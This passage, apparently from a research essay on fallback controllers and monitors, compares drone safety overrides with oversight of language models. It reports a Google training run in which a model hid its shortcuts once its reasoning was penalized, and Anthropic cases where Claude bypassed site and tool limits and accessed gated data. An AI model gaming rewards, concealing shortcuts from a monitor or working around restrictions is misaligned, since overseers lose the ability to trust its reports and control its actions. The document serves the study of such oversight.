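Anthropic has a stricter rule for its own tests of models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Like the drone's takeover rule, the system checks an action before it takes effect, but it does not automatically return control to the model.

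### Evidence on learning

Researchers could directly test whether a language model learns to depend on a fallback by training it with one and then running the same on/off test as in the docking experiments. Two reports from October 2026 are relevant to this question but do not test it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

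During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, so it was not taking fewer of them. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop.

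The result suggests a risk in the usual remedy for dependence, which is to penalise the policy for each override. A drone's network can avoid that penalty only by flying differently, because the monitor measures the distance to the wall independently. But a language model writes some of the text that its monitor reads, so training can change the text without changing the behaviour. In Google's run, however, no fallback replaced the model's actions. The run shows how a model responded to a penalty on its reasoning, and a penalty on overridden actions could have a different effect.

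The other report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits in its own web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

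These restrictions worked like a filter that rejects one action and leaves the capable policy in control. A drone whose network always flies straight at its target would output the same command again, but an agent with many tools can try a different action. This is a reason to halt a task or hand it over after a serious block, as Anthropic's classifier for test environments does.

These cases are still not evidence about learning from a fallback, because no second model or trusted controller took over and Anthropic did not compare models trained with and without such restrictions. Claude may have learned to persist from ordinary training on difficult tasks, where finding another way to complete the task usually earns a reward.
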